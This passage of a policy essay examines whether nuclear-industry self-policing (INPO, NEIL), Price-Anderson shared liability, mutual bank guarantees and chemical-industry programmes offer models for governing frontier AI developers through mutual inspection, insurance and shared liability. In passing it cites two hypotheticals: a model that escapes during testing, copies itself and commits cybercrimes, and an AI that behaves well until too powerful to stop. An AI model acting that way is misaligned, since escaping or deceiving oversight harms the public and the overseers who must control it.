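Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees argued in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997) that self-regulation works best when the government stands ready to step in if it fails. Lenox explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that without outside pressure, firms that pay for extra precautions would lose business to rivals that don't. Lenox calls the threat of regulation the most obvious source of such pressure. The nuclear industry faced this threat from the time it began setting up its own system. According to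 the National Academies, the NRC was considering stricter rules in the early 1980s on how utilities organised and managed their plants.

Firms can free-ride when a government threatens new rules for the whole industry, but a firm can't when the government threatens to close its own plant. New rules would be another shared loss, so each firm can leave it to the others to behave well enough to prevent them. Philadelphia Electric free-rode on the industry's reputation until the NRC closed its Peach Bottom plant.

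Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also concludes that successful schemes need a way to punish members that break the rules. INPO had no legal power to punish anyone, but it could tell the NRC what it knew. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported any serious safety problem they described. The inspectors could not keep copies of the evaluations or base enforcement on them. This compromise kept the regulator informed and gave utilities less reason to hide things from INPO.

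The public could not read INPO's evaluations. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that Public Citizen, a watchdog group, compared some of INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed. Tom Walsh, co-chair of a group that wanted to close the Nine Mile One reactor in New York, complained that an industry watchdog removed the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

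GAO documented a smaller version of the same problem. In early 1990, NRC staff were drafting a public notice about relief valves that several plants had set incorrectly. They dropped it when INPO sent the utilities a warning that the public could not see. NRC staff dropped notices for this reason about 12 times in two years, during which the NRC issued about 180 notices. The facts of the incidents were mostly public already, because utilities had to report them to the NRC, but outsiders could not learn that experts thought the same thing might happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

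INPO also sometimes took the industry's side against the regulator. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO accused the NRC's regional staff of intruding on the work of plant managers, and that the NRC's chairman asked for an independent investigation. The complaint may have been fair, since Pate had made a similar point about Peach Bottom, where he thought layers of outside checks were undermining the plant's managers. But INPO also had an obvious interest in making it, because its board consists of utility executives.

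Two sets of inspectors did not prevent the most serious lapse since 1979, at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. INPO had by then been evaluating American plants for more than twenty years. Its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it had noticed more than the NRC.

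In a response printed in the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that Davis-Besse had long failed to assess safety and correct faults properly, and that the NRC's performance indicators had missed these failures. The group also accused plant owners of lobbying to change the definitions and thresholds until every indicator was green. An industry can therefore improve on all its official measures while a dangerous fault grows at one plant, particularly if the owners help choose the measures.

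### Whether AI developers could copy it

Ellis subtitled his 2015 talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Drawing on voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, they conclude that similar schemes could play an important part in making frontier AI safer.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw conclusions about AI. Most are about weapons, treaties and rivalry between states, but a newer group, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic, deals with domestic safety regulation. Writers who favour the comparison stress that both technologies could transform society, have civilian and military uses, and could cause enormous harm. Sceptics reply that software is harder to monitor than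 nuclear material, that AI changes much faster, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. INPO depended on several conditions that AI developers only partly share.

#### The number of firms

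INPO worked even though the industry had many utilities. In 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant. In 1995, 45 companies operated reactors, and mergers and sales had reduced that number to 25 by 2012. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, which should make it easier to share the cost of inspection and to notice who isn't paying.

On the other hand, management by embarrassment may not suit such a small group. A utility executive heard his bad rating in front of peers who mostly could not take his customers. The head of an AI company would hear it in front of his closest competitors, whose sales staff would want to use it to win customers from him. INPO also included every American nuclear operator, while a club of leading American AI developers would leave out the Chinese companies and any developer just behind the frontier that preferred not to join.

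#### Similar plants

Taylor and Wolak cite Lester and McCabe's finding that American utilities lost considerable efficiency by using so many different reactor technologies, while France standardised its designs and ran its plants better much sooner. INPO could still compare American plants because it focused so heavily on the people who ran them. An inspector does not need to be an expert on a particular reactor to notice that its supervisors never correct anyone.

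An inspection body for AI could likewise ask who has the authority to stop a training run, whether staff report near misses, and what happens when a safety team objects to a release. Hatz notes that many writers worry about how opaque AI systems are, but this opacity is a bigger obstacle to judging a model than to judging the company that builds it. Developers could also copy INPO's warning system. One of the works Hatz reviews, by Ortega, recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Otherwise, a developer could decide after an embarrassing failure that it wasn't worth reporting.

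The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. The owners of most American reactors have received or expect licence extensions that would let the reactors run for almost 60 years, so an evaluation every 17 months could catch a slow decline. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in 17 months, and each new model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked, so inspectors would have to be on site nearly all the time.

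#### Competition

In the 1980s most utilities still had local monopolies, and regulators set their prices so that they could recover any reasonable cost, including the cost of safety. This probably made mutual inspection much easier to accept.

Taylor and Wolak warn that competition can change these incentives. Many American plants now sell electricity at market prices, which averaged around $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour when Taylor and Wolak wrote but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with costs of $15 per megawatt-hour would make a profit of about $40,000 an hour at normal prices and almost $3 million at the Texas peak. Its owner would have a strong reason to delay a repair until prices fell. The leading AI developers may feel similar pressure whenever a rival is about to release something.

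INPO survived the arrival of competition, and the plants' capacity factors kept rising, so competition does not necessarily destroy mutual inspection. But electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, so an engineer from a rival utility who inspected a reactor would learn little that could win customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a great deal. An AI version of INPO would probably have to rely on permanent staff who could not return to a competitor soon after leaving. Alternatively, developers could use outside auditors. Some proposals Hatz reviews would let private firms audit a developer's management and security under public supervision, and leave the most safety-critical tests of its models to a public body.

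#### A shared memory

AI developers have had no accident like Three Mile Island to convince them all of the danger. Hatz reports that many writers see the lack of agreement about the risks as one of the main differences between the two fields.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that an institution can outlast the fear that led to its creation. INPO is still operating more than 45 years after the accident, and the chairman of the NRC appeared at its conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Few of the people INPO inspects today can have been working in the industry in 1979. If AI developers set up a similar institution after a bad scare, it might last, provided they did so before the fear faded.

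#### A regulator with a licence to withdraw

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which heard evidence about INPO in 2010, concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. Some of the writers in Hatz's review therefore want AI to have a single external oversight body with a clear mandate, and several see the NRC as a possible model.

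The NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote, and no company can run a reactor in the United States without its licence. No American agency has that power over frontier AI systems, and no agency anywhere has it over developers in every country. After Chernobyl, the nuclear industry founded an international version of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. No worldwide regulator backs it, and Tepco was a member when the Fukushima accident happened.

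AI developers could set up a joint inspectorate without waiting for a licensing agency, and it might find many problems that they would be glad to fix. If a developer refused to listen, the inspectorate's president could write to its board, as Pate did. But Pate was writing to directors who needed the government's permission to restart reactors that had been idle for nine months.

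## Paying for each other's disasters: mutual insurance and shared liability

The utilities that funded INPO already had money at stake in one another's reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits a nuclear company's liability to the public after an accident, and a 1975 amendment required every operator of a large reactor to help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant. A government can therefore create shared exposure in an industry that has little of its own. Companies can also create it by contract when they form a mutual insurer, which is owned by the firms it insures. Whether they then watch one another more closely seems to depend on what power they get when they share the costs.

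### The nuclear industry's shared bill

Price-Anderson insurance has two layers. Plant owners buy the first from a pool of ordinary insurance companies, and it covers $500 million of damage to the public at each site. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025. If an accident does more damage than the first layer covers, the owners of all large reactors split the rest, paying an equal share for each reactor. They pay nothing for this second layer until an accident happens.

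The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits. An owner can owe up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, or $165.9 million with a 5 percent surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers together can pay about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether victims get anything beyond that. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

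Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $2.5 billion is split evenly among the 95 reactors, at $26.3 million each. A company with ten reactors pays $263 million, whether the accident happened at one of them or a thousand miles away. An owner pays as much for a rival's accident as for its own, so shared exposure within this layer is 1. But an owner with a single reactor pays only about 1 percent of the shared damage it causes. The prospect of losing the reactor itself gives it a much stronger reason to be careful.

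Owners have never had to make these payments. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, more than any other American accident, and the first layer covered all of it. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima would far exceed both layers. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public there exceeded $90 billion. A similar accident at one American site, with three reactors releasing radiation, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because damage could exceed it, while supporters say victims can count on being paid quickly up to that amount.

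Trout notes that the utilities began to police themselves effectively only after Three Mile Island, when the amendment was already four years old. This is weaker evidence against shared liability than it seems. The standard policy, printed in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*), took effect only in August 1977, less than two years before the accident. An owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, which was very little compared with the cost of cancelling a half-built plant.

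The law also gave the utilities no way to act on any worry it caused them, since it did not let one company inspect another's reactor, charge it more or refuse to cover it. Trout complains that the rates are essentially flat, so a utility owes the same whether it runs its reactor well or badly.

Charging by the reactor can also produce strange results. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, while six large reactors would owe up to $995.6 million. NuScale has designed a plant with 77-megawatt reactors, which fall below the scheme's 100-megawatt threshold, so the plant's owner would owe nothing to the shared layer. Congress had reasons to charge small reactors less, but a law that shared the cost of AI disasters would need thresholds too, and developers would have a reason to stay just below them.

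### An insurer that can refuse

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) gives the same companies more control over one another. It is a mutual insurer formed in 1980 in response to Three Mile Island, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. It pays for damage to the plants and for cleaning them up, rather than for the harm to the public that Price-Anderson covers.

The members are liable for more than their premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's (NEIL's) *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set a premium of $4.785 million for the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, for the year from April 2014. It also let NEIL demand up to $47.85 million more, ten times the premium. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can make such demands of every member. NEIL can also return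 money to members when losses are low.

NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections to judge them. Its own engineers also work with the plants to prevent losses. The NRC requires every owner to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating its site, and NEIL is currently the only company that sells it. A utility that lost its NEIL cover would therefore struggle to meet the NRC's requirement.

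Refusing to insure a careless utility punishes it without making anyone else's reactor less safe. The five developers in the earlier model had no punishment like this. The threat of refusal probably matters more than the further payments, since $47.85 million is small compared with the value of a reactor. But nobody has measured how much of the industry's improvement was due to NEIL, and as with INPO, every American plant belongs, so there are no American non-members to compare.

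### Banks that guaranteed one another

American banks provide a better comparison, because different states tried different arrangements. Before the Civil War, banks issued their own paper money, which could become worthless if the bank failed. Six states set up schemes to protect the public. FDIC (2024), a history by the federal agency that insures bank deposits today, describes three designs:

- New York, Vermont and Michigan had insurance funds, which repaid the creditors of failed banks;
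- Indiana had no fund and made the surviving banks guarantee a failed bank's debts;
- Ohio and Iowa combined a mutual guarantee with a fund that could reimburse the banks that had paid.

The economist Charles Calomiris compared these schemes and concluded that the mutual guarantees had worked best. Indiana's system operated for about thirty years without a member bank failing. New York's fund, by contrast, ran out of money in the early 1840s after a series of failures.

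Calomiris attributed the difference to the size of the groups and the power their members had. The mutual schemes never had more than a few dozen banks, and a failure could cost the survivors a great deal. Each bank had a representative on the board that ran the system, and the board could restrict or close a reckless member. In the fund states, a bank's contribution was limited and a state authority with few powers supervised the banks, so bankers could do little about a competitor they thought was taking foolish risks.

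Between 1908 and 1917, eight states tried deposit insurance again, mostly in farming regions. These schemes were usually much larger, with hundreds of members. Calomiris and Jaremski found that the insurance led banks to take more risk, because depositors no longer had a reason to care which banks were sound. As farm prices rose during the First World War, insured banks competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

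The other members did not take over the monitoring because each had too little at stake. If a bank fails and leaves $1 million in debts, each of 20 surviving banks owes $50,000, which might justify sending someone to inspect a suspicious competitor's books. If there are 1,000 survivors, each owes $1,000 and would rather pay it than hire an examiner.

Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, argues that the mutual guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa were less successful than their admirers claim. They did not prevent banking panics. There were only three such systems, and Iowa's lasted about seven years. All three ended in the 1860s, when a federal tax on state banknotes pushed banks into the new national system, so they never went through the worse crises that came later. The states that chose mutual guarantees may also have had sounder banks to begin with.

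If Calomiris is right, AI developers have only one of the two advantages. They are fewer than Indiana's banks were, so each would owe a large part of any shared bill, but no developer sits on a board that could restrict a competitor.

### Group loans in the Philippines

A randomised experiment can avoid some of these doubts about cause and effect. The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran two on small loans in the Philippines, where a bank lent to groups of women and made the members of each group repay any loan that another member didn't. Supporters of this shared liability thought it explained why poor borrowers with no collateral repaid so reliably, because neighbours know who can be trusted and can put pressure on anyone who falls behind.

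In the first experiment, Giné and Karlan randomly chose half of 169 existing lending centres, each with about twenty women. In the chosen centres, the bank stopped making borrowers responsible for each other's debts. Over the next three years, repayment was no worse there than in the centres that kept group liability. The second experiment covered villages where the bank was starting to lend. Giné and Karlan assigned each village to group liability, individual liability, or a switch from one to the other after a first loan. Repayment rates again did not differ.

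The borrowers kept meeting and repaying in front of one another after the bank released them from each other's debts. They may have repaid because they wanted to look reliable to their neighbours, rather than because of shared liability, as lenders had thought. Utility executives similarly hated to hear a bad rating read out among their peers. Shared liability may have mattered more to some borrowers, since women with weaker social ties were more likely to have trouble repaying after the bank removed it.

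Everyone at the meeting knows within a week when somebody misses a payment on a small loan, while an AI developer could neglect safety for years before anything went wrong. Still, the loans are a reason not to assume that companies will behave better because a law makes them pay for one another. If what mattered was that peers could see who hadn't paid, developers might get much of the same benefit by showing one another their safety records, without sharing liability.

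### Dividing the bill for an AI catastrophe

In 2025, Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other developers should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and bases it on the guaranty associations that American states use for insurance companies. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims.

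Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it poses. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula that includes the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The responsible company would normally have to run out of money before the others paid anything, a condition he calls an exhaustion threshold.

Suppose Developer A causes $100 billion of damage (Friedman cites $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina) and can pay only $30 billion. The other four developers owe the remaining $70 billion, which the table divides among them using invented risk weights. The last column assumes that Developer D can pay only $10 billion and that the law makes the other three cover the rest of its share.

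| Developer | Risk weight | Share of the bill | Share if D can pay only $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $28 billion | $30 billion |
| C | 30% | $21 billion | $22.5 billion |
| D | 20% | $14 billion | $10 billion |
| E | 10% | $7 billion | $7.5 billion |

Without the scheme, the victims would have lost the $70 billion. If Developer E could pay at most $20 billion for a catastrophe it caused, its shared exposure under the law would be 0.35, counting damages alone. That is several times the rough estimates of 0.05 to 0.1 for Japanese utilities after Fukushima.

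The scheme also gives the other four developers together more than twice as much at stake in Developer A's safety as Developer A has. Lowering the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point saves Developer A $300 million on average, because it can't lose more than $30 billion, and saves the other four a total of $700 million.

Friedman expects companies in this position to find their own ways to reduce the danger. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems, or form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. He would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that they could legally cooperate.

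But Developer A does not have to agree to any of this. The other four must cover its unpaid damages whether or not it lets them inspect its laboratories, so the most careless company has the least reason to agree. The operators under Price-Anderson were in a similar position before INPO and NEIL existed. A law that made developers pay for one another's damages would probably work better if it also let them inspect one another, or required them all to join a body that could inspect them.

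The proposed formula has a related weakness, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same even if only one tested its models thoroughly, and the careful one could reduce its share only by shrinking. Friedman wants the shares to reward safer companies, which would require some judgement of how they behave, like the one NEIL gets from INPO.

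#### Moral hazard

A developer whose rivals will pay for its mistakes could become careless, like Heimer's insured shipowner. Friedman's exhaustion threshold addresses this problem well for Developer A. The developer would lose its whole $30 billion in a catastrophe with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no new reason to be careless.

The answer is less convincing if the others start paying at a lower level of loss. If they covered everything above the first $10 billion, Developer A's own stake would fall by two-thirds. Friedman suggests reducing the moral hazard by treating the others' payments as a loan that the responsible company must repay, or by cutting that company off from government grants. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, because a developer that can't pay leaves its victims with the loss. If its competitors bore that loss instead, it would fall on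 people with more expertise and a strong motive to object, though they would again need some way to influence the developer.

#### Firms too important to fail

Friedman considers an earlier trigger because the responsible company might be about to make an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous competitor if it collapsed. The triggers he considers include a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, and a decision by a government official.

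A developer that seems too valuable to lose might expect to be rescued, and so might its competitors. Trout observes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. If taxpayers pay first, the shared liability never takes effect and developers have no financial reason to watch one another. Under Price-Anderson, the government originally promised to pay part of the damages itself but later shifted that burden to the industry, which was a step in the right direction.

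The bill would also arrive just after a catastrophe, when frightened investors might be withdrawing money from every developer. A demand for $28 billion could then ruin a company that had done nothing wrong. Price-Anderson's annual limit reduces this danger. Developer B would pay $4 billion a year for seven years, but the victims would have to wait for the money.

### Paying before the accident

Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes that harm outsiders, so that developers start paying before anything has gone wrong. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Ordinary policies are little help with disasters of this size because they have low limits for a single claim and nearly all exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

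He would like one specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers, preferably a mutual that they own. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, might profit from compulsory insurance but could equally lose business to such a mutual.

The case for a single insurer is that competing insurers may underprice their policies to win customers, and each has less reason to pay for safety research that also benefits the others. An insurer that covered every leading developer would gain from any discovery that made all of them safer, and would not care which of them won the race. Trout points to American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars, but he admits that such cooperation is unusual.

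Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. A developer that bought cover from its own captive would only be moving money between its own accounts, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect the developer. In a mutual, the other members would lose money if they admitted a careless developer. If insurance were mandatory, they could also keep that developer from operating by refusing to insure it, a power that Friedman's proposal leaves out. They might be tempted to use this power against a careful newcomer as well.

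#### Developers that cannot pay

Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy for firms that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they would owe. The premium makes a firm pay for the risk in advance, and if being careful lowers the premium, the firm has a reason to be careful. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that requiring insurance can improve results.

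Trout does not think this is the main problem at the largest AI companies. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was using figures from early 2025, and both have grown much larger since. He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

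He may well be right, in which case the value of his proposal lies mainly in the insurer's inspections and research. Friedman is concerned with much larger losses. $20 billion would have paid for less than a sixth of the damage from Katrina. Friedman explains in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the two proposals can work together, because insurance would raise the point at which the other developers had to pay. If Developer A had $20 billion of cover, the others would owe $50 billion instead of $70 billion, and Developer D could barely afford its share.

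Neither would be enough for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is more than fourteen times the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. The whole industry could not pay damages on that scale, so making developers liable for one another would give them no extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse.

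#### Risks that nobody can price

Insurers usually base premiums on past losses, but AI has had no catastrophes. An insurer that charged far too little would go bankrupt after the first disaster, and one that charged far too much might stop a small developer from operating.

The overall level of the premium matters less in a mutual, because it can return the surplus if its members have paid too much and charge them more if they have paid too little, as NEIL can. A developer's incentive to take care also depends less on the level of its premium than on how the premium changes with its behaviour, a distinction Trout draws in passing. A $30 million discount for adopting a precaution gives the developer the same incentive to adopt it whether the full premium is $100 million or $300 million.

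The insurer still has to know which precautions to reward with a discount. INPO's inspectors could learn from mishaps at dozens of similar reactors, but the precautions that mattered for last year's AI models may be irrelevant to next year's. An insurer that guesses wrong could make developers spend money on paperwork. Trout acknowledges that critics of insurance have documented such box-ticking in other industries, and have also found insurers that helped their customers hide information.

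Insurance regulators would face the same uncertainty. Under European rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5 percent confidence, so that it should fail no more than once in 200 years. Nobody can reliably calculate a one-in-200-year loss for frontier AI. A cautious regulator might require so much capital that the insurer could offer little cover.

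#### When nobody can collect

Liability can't deter a catastrophe that would leave no courts to award damages or nobody alive to receive them. Friedman's scheme and Price-Anderson's shared layer both collect money after a disaster, so a developer concerned only with what it would owe could ignore any disaster bad enough to prevent collection. Its managers would presumably still want to avoid being killed, but liability would not strengthen that incentive.

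Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. He argues that precautions against lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the greatest ones, to the extent that they have common causes. This seems plausible for some dangers, such as biological weapons, because a developer that stops its models from helping with them makes both a local outbreak and a global pandemic less likely. The argument is less plausible for an AI system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because there might be no smaller accident to prevent or learn from.

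Payments made in advance could still influence a developer in these cases. Trout has proposed that governments charge each developer a premium for disasters that no private company will insure, in proportion to the risk it creates, and spend the money on safety. He recognises that this would really be a tax. A developer could lower its tax by making its systems safer, and would save money every year even if the disaster never happened. The government would have to estimate how likely extinction is with no record of past losses, and experts' estimates range from almost nothing to more than half.

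## Chemicals, offshore oil, aviation and tobacco: what firms cooperated to do

Firms that could lose money from one another's disasters have a reason to watch each other, but they may not use what they learn to improve safety. They can also cooperate to reassure the public or hide the evidence. Chemical companies, oil companies, airlines and cigarette makers each faced a threat to their whole industry, and they responded very differently.

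### Responsible Care

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers soon became reluctant to cover any American business that handled chemicals, even if it had no connection to the plant and its work posed no danger to the public. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later said that a company could have the best performance in the world and still be hurt by somebody else's accident.

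In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The association could enforce little of it, according to King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded themselves once a year. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

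An industry program that any company can join is most useful to companies with poor records. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurance sold to everybody at the same price, for example, appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A chemical company with a poor record could likewise join Responsible Care and look much like its cleaner competitors. It might even make less effort after joining, because campaigners and regulators would be less likely to single it out.

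King and Lenox tested this with government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were indeed more likely to be members. Large companies and those with famous names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to be members.

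Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test has limited statistical power because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

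Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so it is hard to compare members fairly with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, mention that members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 percent for non-members. The program may not explain this difference. Members may have had more pollution to cut, or faced stricter laws that would have forced them to cut it anyway.

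Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. Suppose local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants like the one in Louisiana better show the effect of membership itself.

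*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the study, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The earlier version found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. The figure evidently depends on the method, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

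#### Accidents

The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When members were matched with non-members that had similar observed characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent if the starting rate was the same. Even at the lower estimate, the programme would save $180 million a year.

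*Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, counted at least 25,188 accidents at member companies' facilities since 1990 and found no decline. This does not refute the other study, because PIRG did not compare members with non-members, whose accidents could have become more frequent. PIRG also seems to have counted many small incidents.

A single programme could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, so managers already want to prevent one and may welcome a competitor's advice. Legal emissions spread slowly over a neighbourhood and harm the company much less. Voluntary cooperation seems to work better when firms mainly lack knowledge than when they lack a reason to act on it.

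#### Reassuring the neighbours

Responsible Care did protect the industry's share prices. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and afterwards the loss was negligible.

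The companies that had the accidents lost about 1.4 percent on average over the whole period. If that figure held throughout, shared exposure rose from about 0.2 before Bhopal to 0.8 after it, then fell to almost nothing. These estimates are rough because a company's loss from its own accident probably changed after Bhopal too. But they suggest that one disaster can multiply an industry's shared exposure, and that a few years of public relations may bring it down again.

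Accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think the most likely reason is outreach. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, and that the company's openness mattered a lot to him. Barnett and King did not measure the outreach directly, but they checked whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded and found no significant sign of that.

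Reassuring people can be honest. An explosion in Texas may reveal little about a plant in Ohio, and neighbours who had toured the Ohio plant would have been right to worry less. But the companies that reassured people were, on average, dirtier than their competitors.

Reassurance also gives firms less reason to police each other. In the five-developer model, a developer gains less from a rival's care as shared exposure falls. A chemical company in 1988 had good reason to worry about how its competitors ran their plants. By 1995, if these estimates are right, an ordinary accident at a competitor would hardly have affected the company's own share price, so it had little reason to insist on higher standards.

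#### What certification added

The association strengthened the programme in 2002. According to Quality Digest, each member then had to have an outside auditor certify its headquarters and plants, and to report performance data for publication on the association's website. Barnett and King mention reports that the association also began disciplining lax members.

Certification became mandatory in 2005, and two studies have compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions from 821 plants. These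 results give little support to the idea that outside auditors can fix a weak programme, although some members may have improved in the three years before the deadline, which would make any effect harder to detect.

The auditors mainly certified that a company had a suitable management system. A plant can have excellent procedures for reviewing its emissions and still emit a lot. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its safety paperwork without anyone learning whether its models were dangerous.

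### Offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The American government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, including by companies with no connection to the rig.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted both stronger regulation and what its *Safety is not proprietary* called "a fundamental transformation" of the industry's safety culture. It suggested a self-policing body modelled on INPO. Weaver, a legal scholar, cites the commission's finding that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation.

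It also recognised that oil companies would find INPO hard to copy. Oil & Gas Journal lists the differences. The oil industry has more companies than nuclear power does, and their rigs move from site to site. They use more varied technology, and there can be several right ways to drill a well. Oil executives who act together run a greater risk of breaking competition law than executives of regulated utilities do. Inspectors from a competitor might also learn trade secrets. AI developers share most of these problems, though there are fewer developers than oil companies.

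The American Petroleum Institute (API) and other industry groups responded by creating the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center was supposed to bring a new safety culture, but API, which already lobbied for the industry and wrote its technical standards, administers it (Winter, 2022). API (2020) says that federal offshore rules incorporate more than 100 of its standards, and investigators of the spill had criticised the government for relying on them.

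The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal regulator, requires each offshore operator to have a safety management system and to have it audited at least every three years. The Center accredits private firms to carry out the audits rather than sending its own inspectors to every rig. The auditors certify members that correct the faults found in the audit, and they send the Center their reports, with company names removed, so that others can learn from them. A company can drill in the Gulf without joining the Center.

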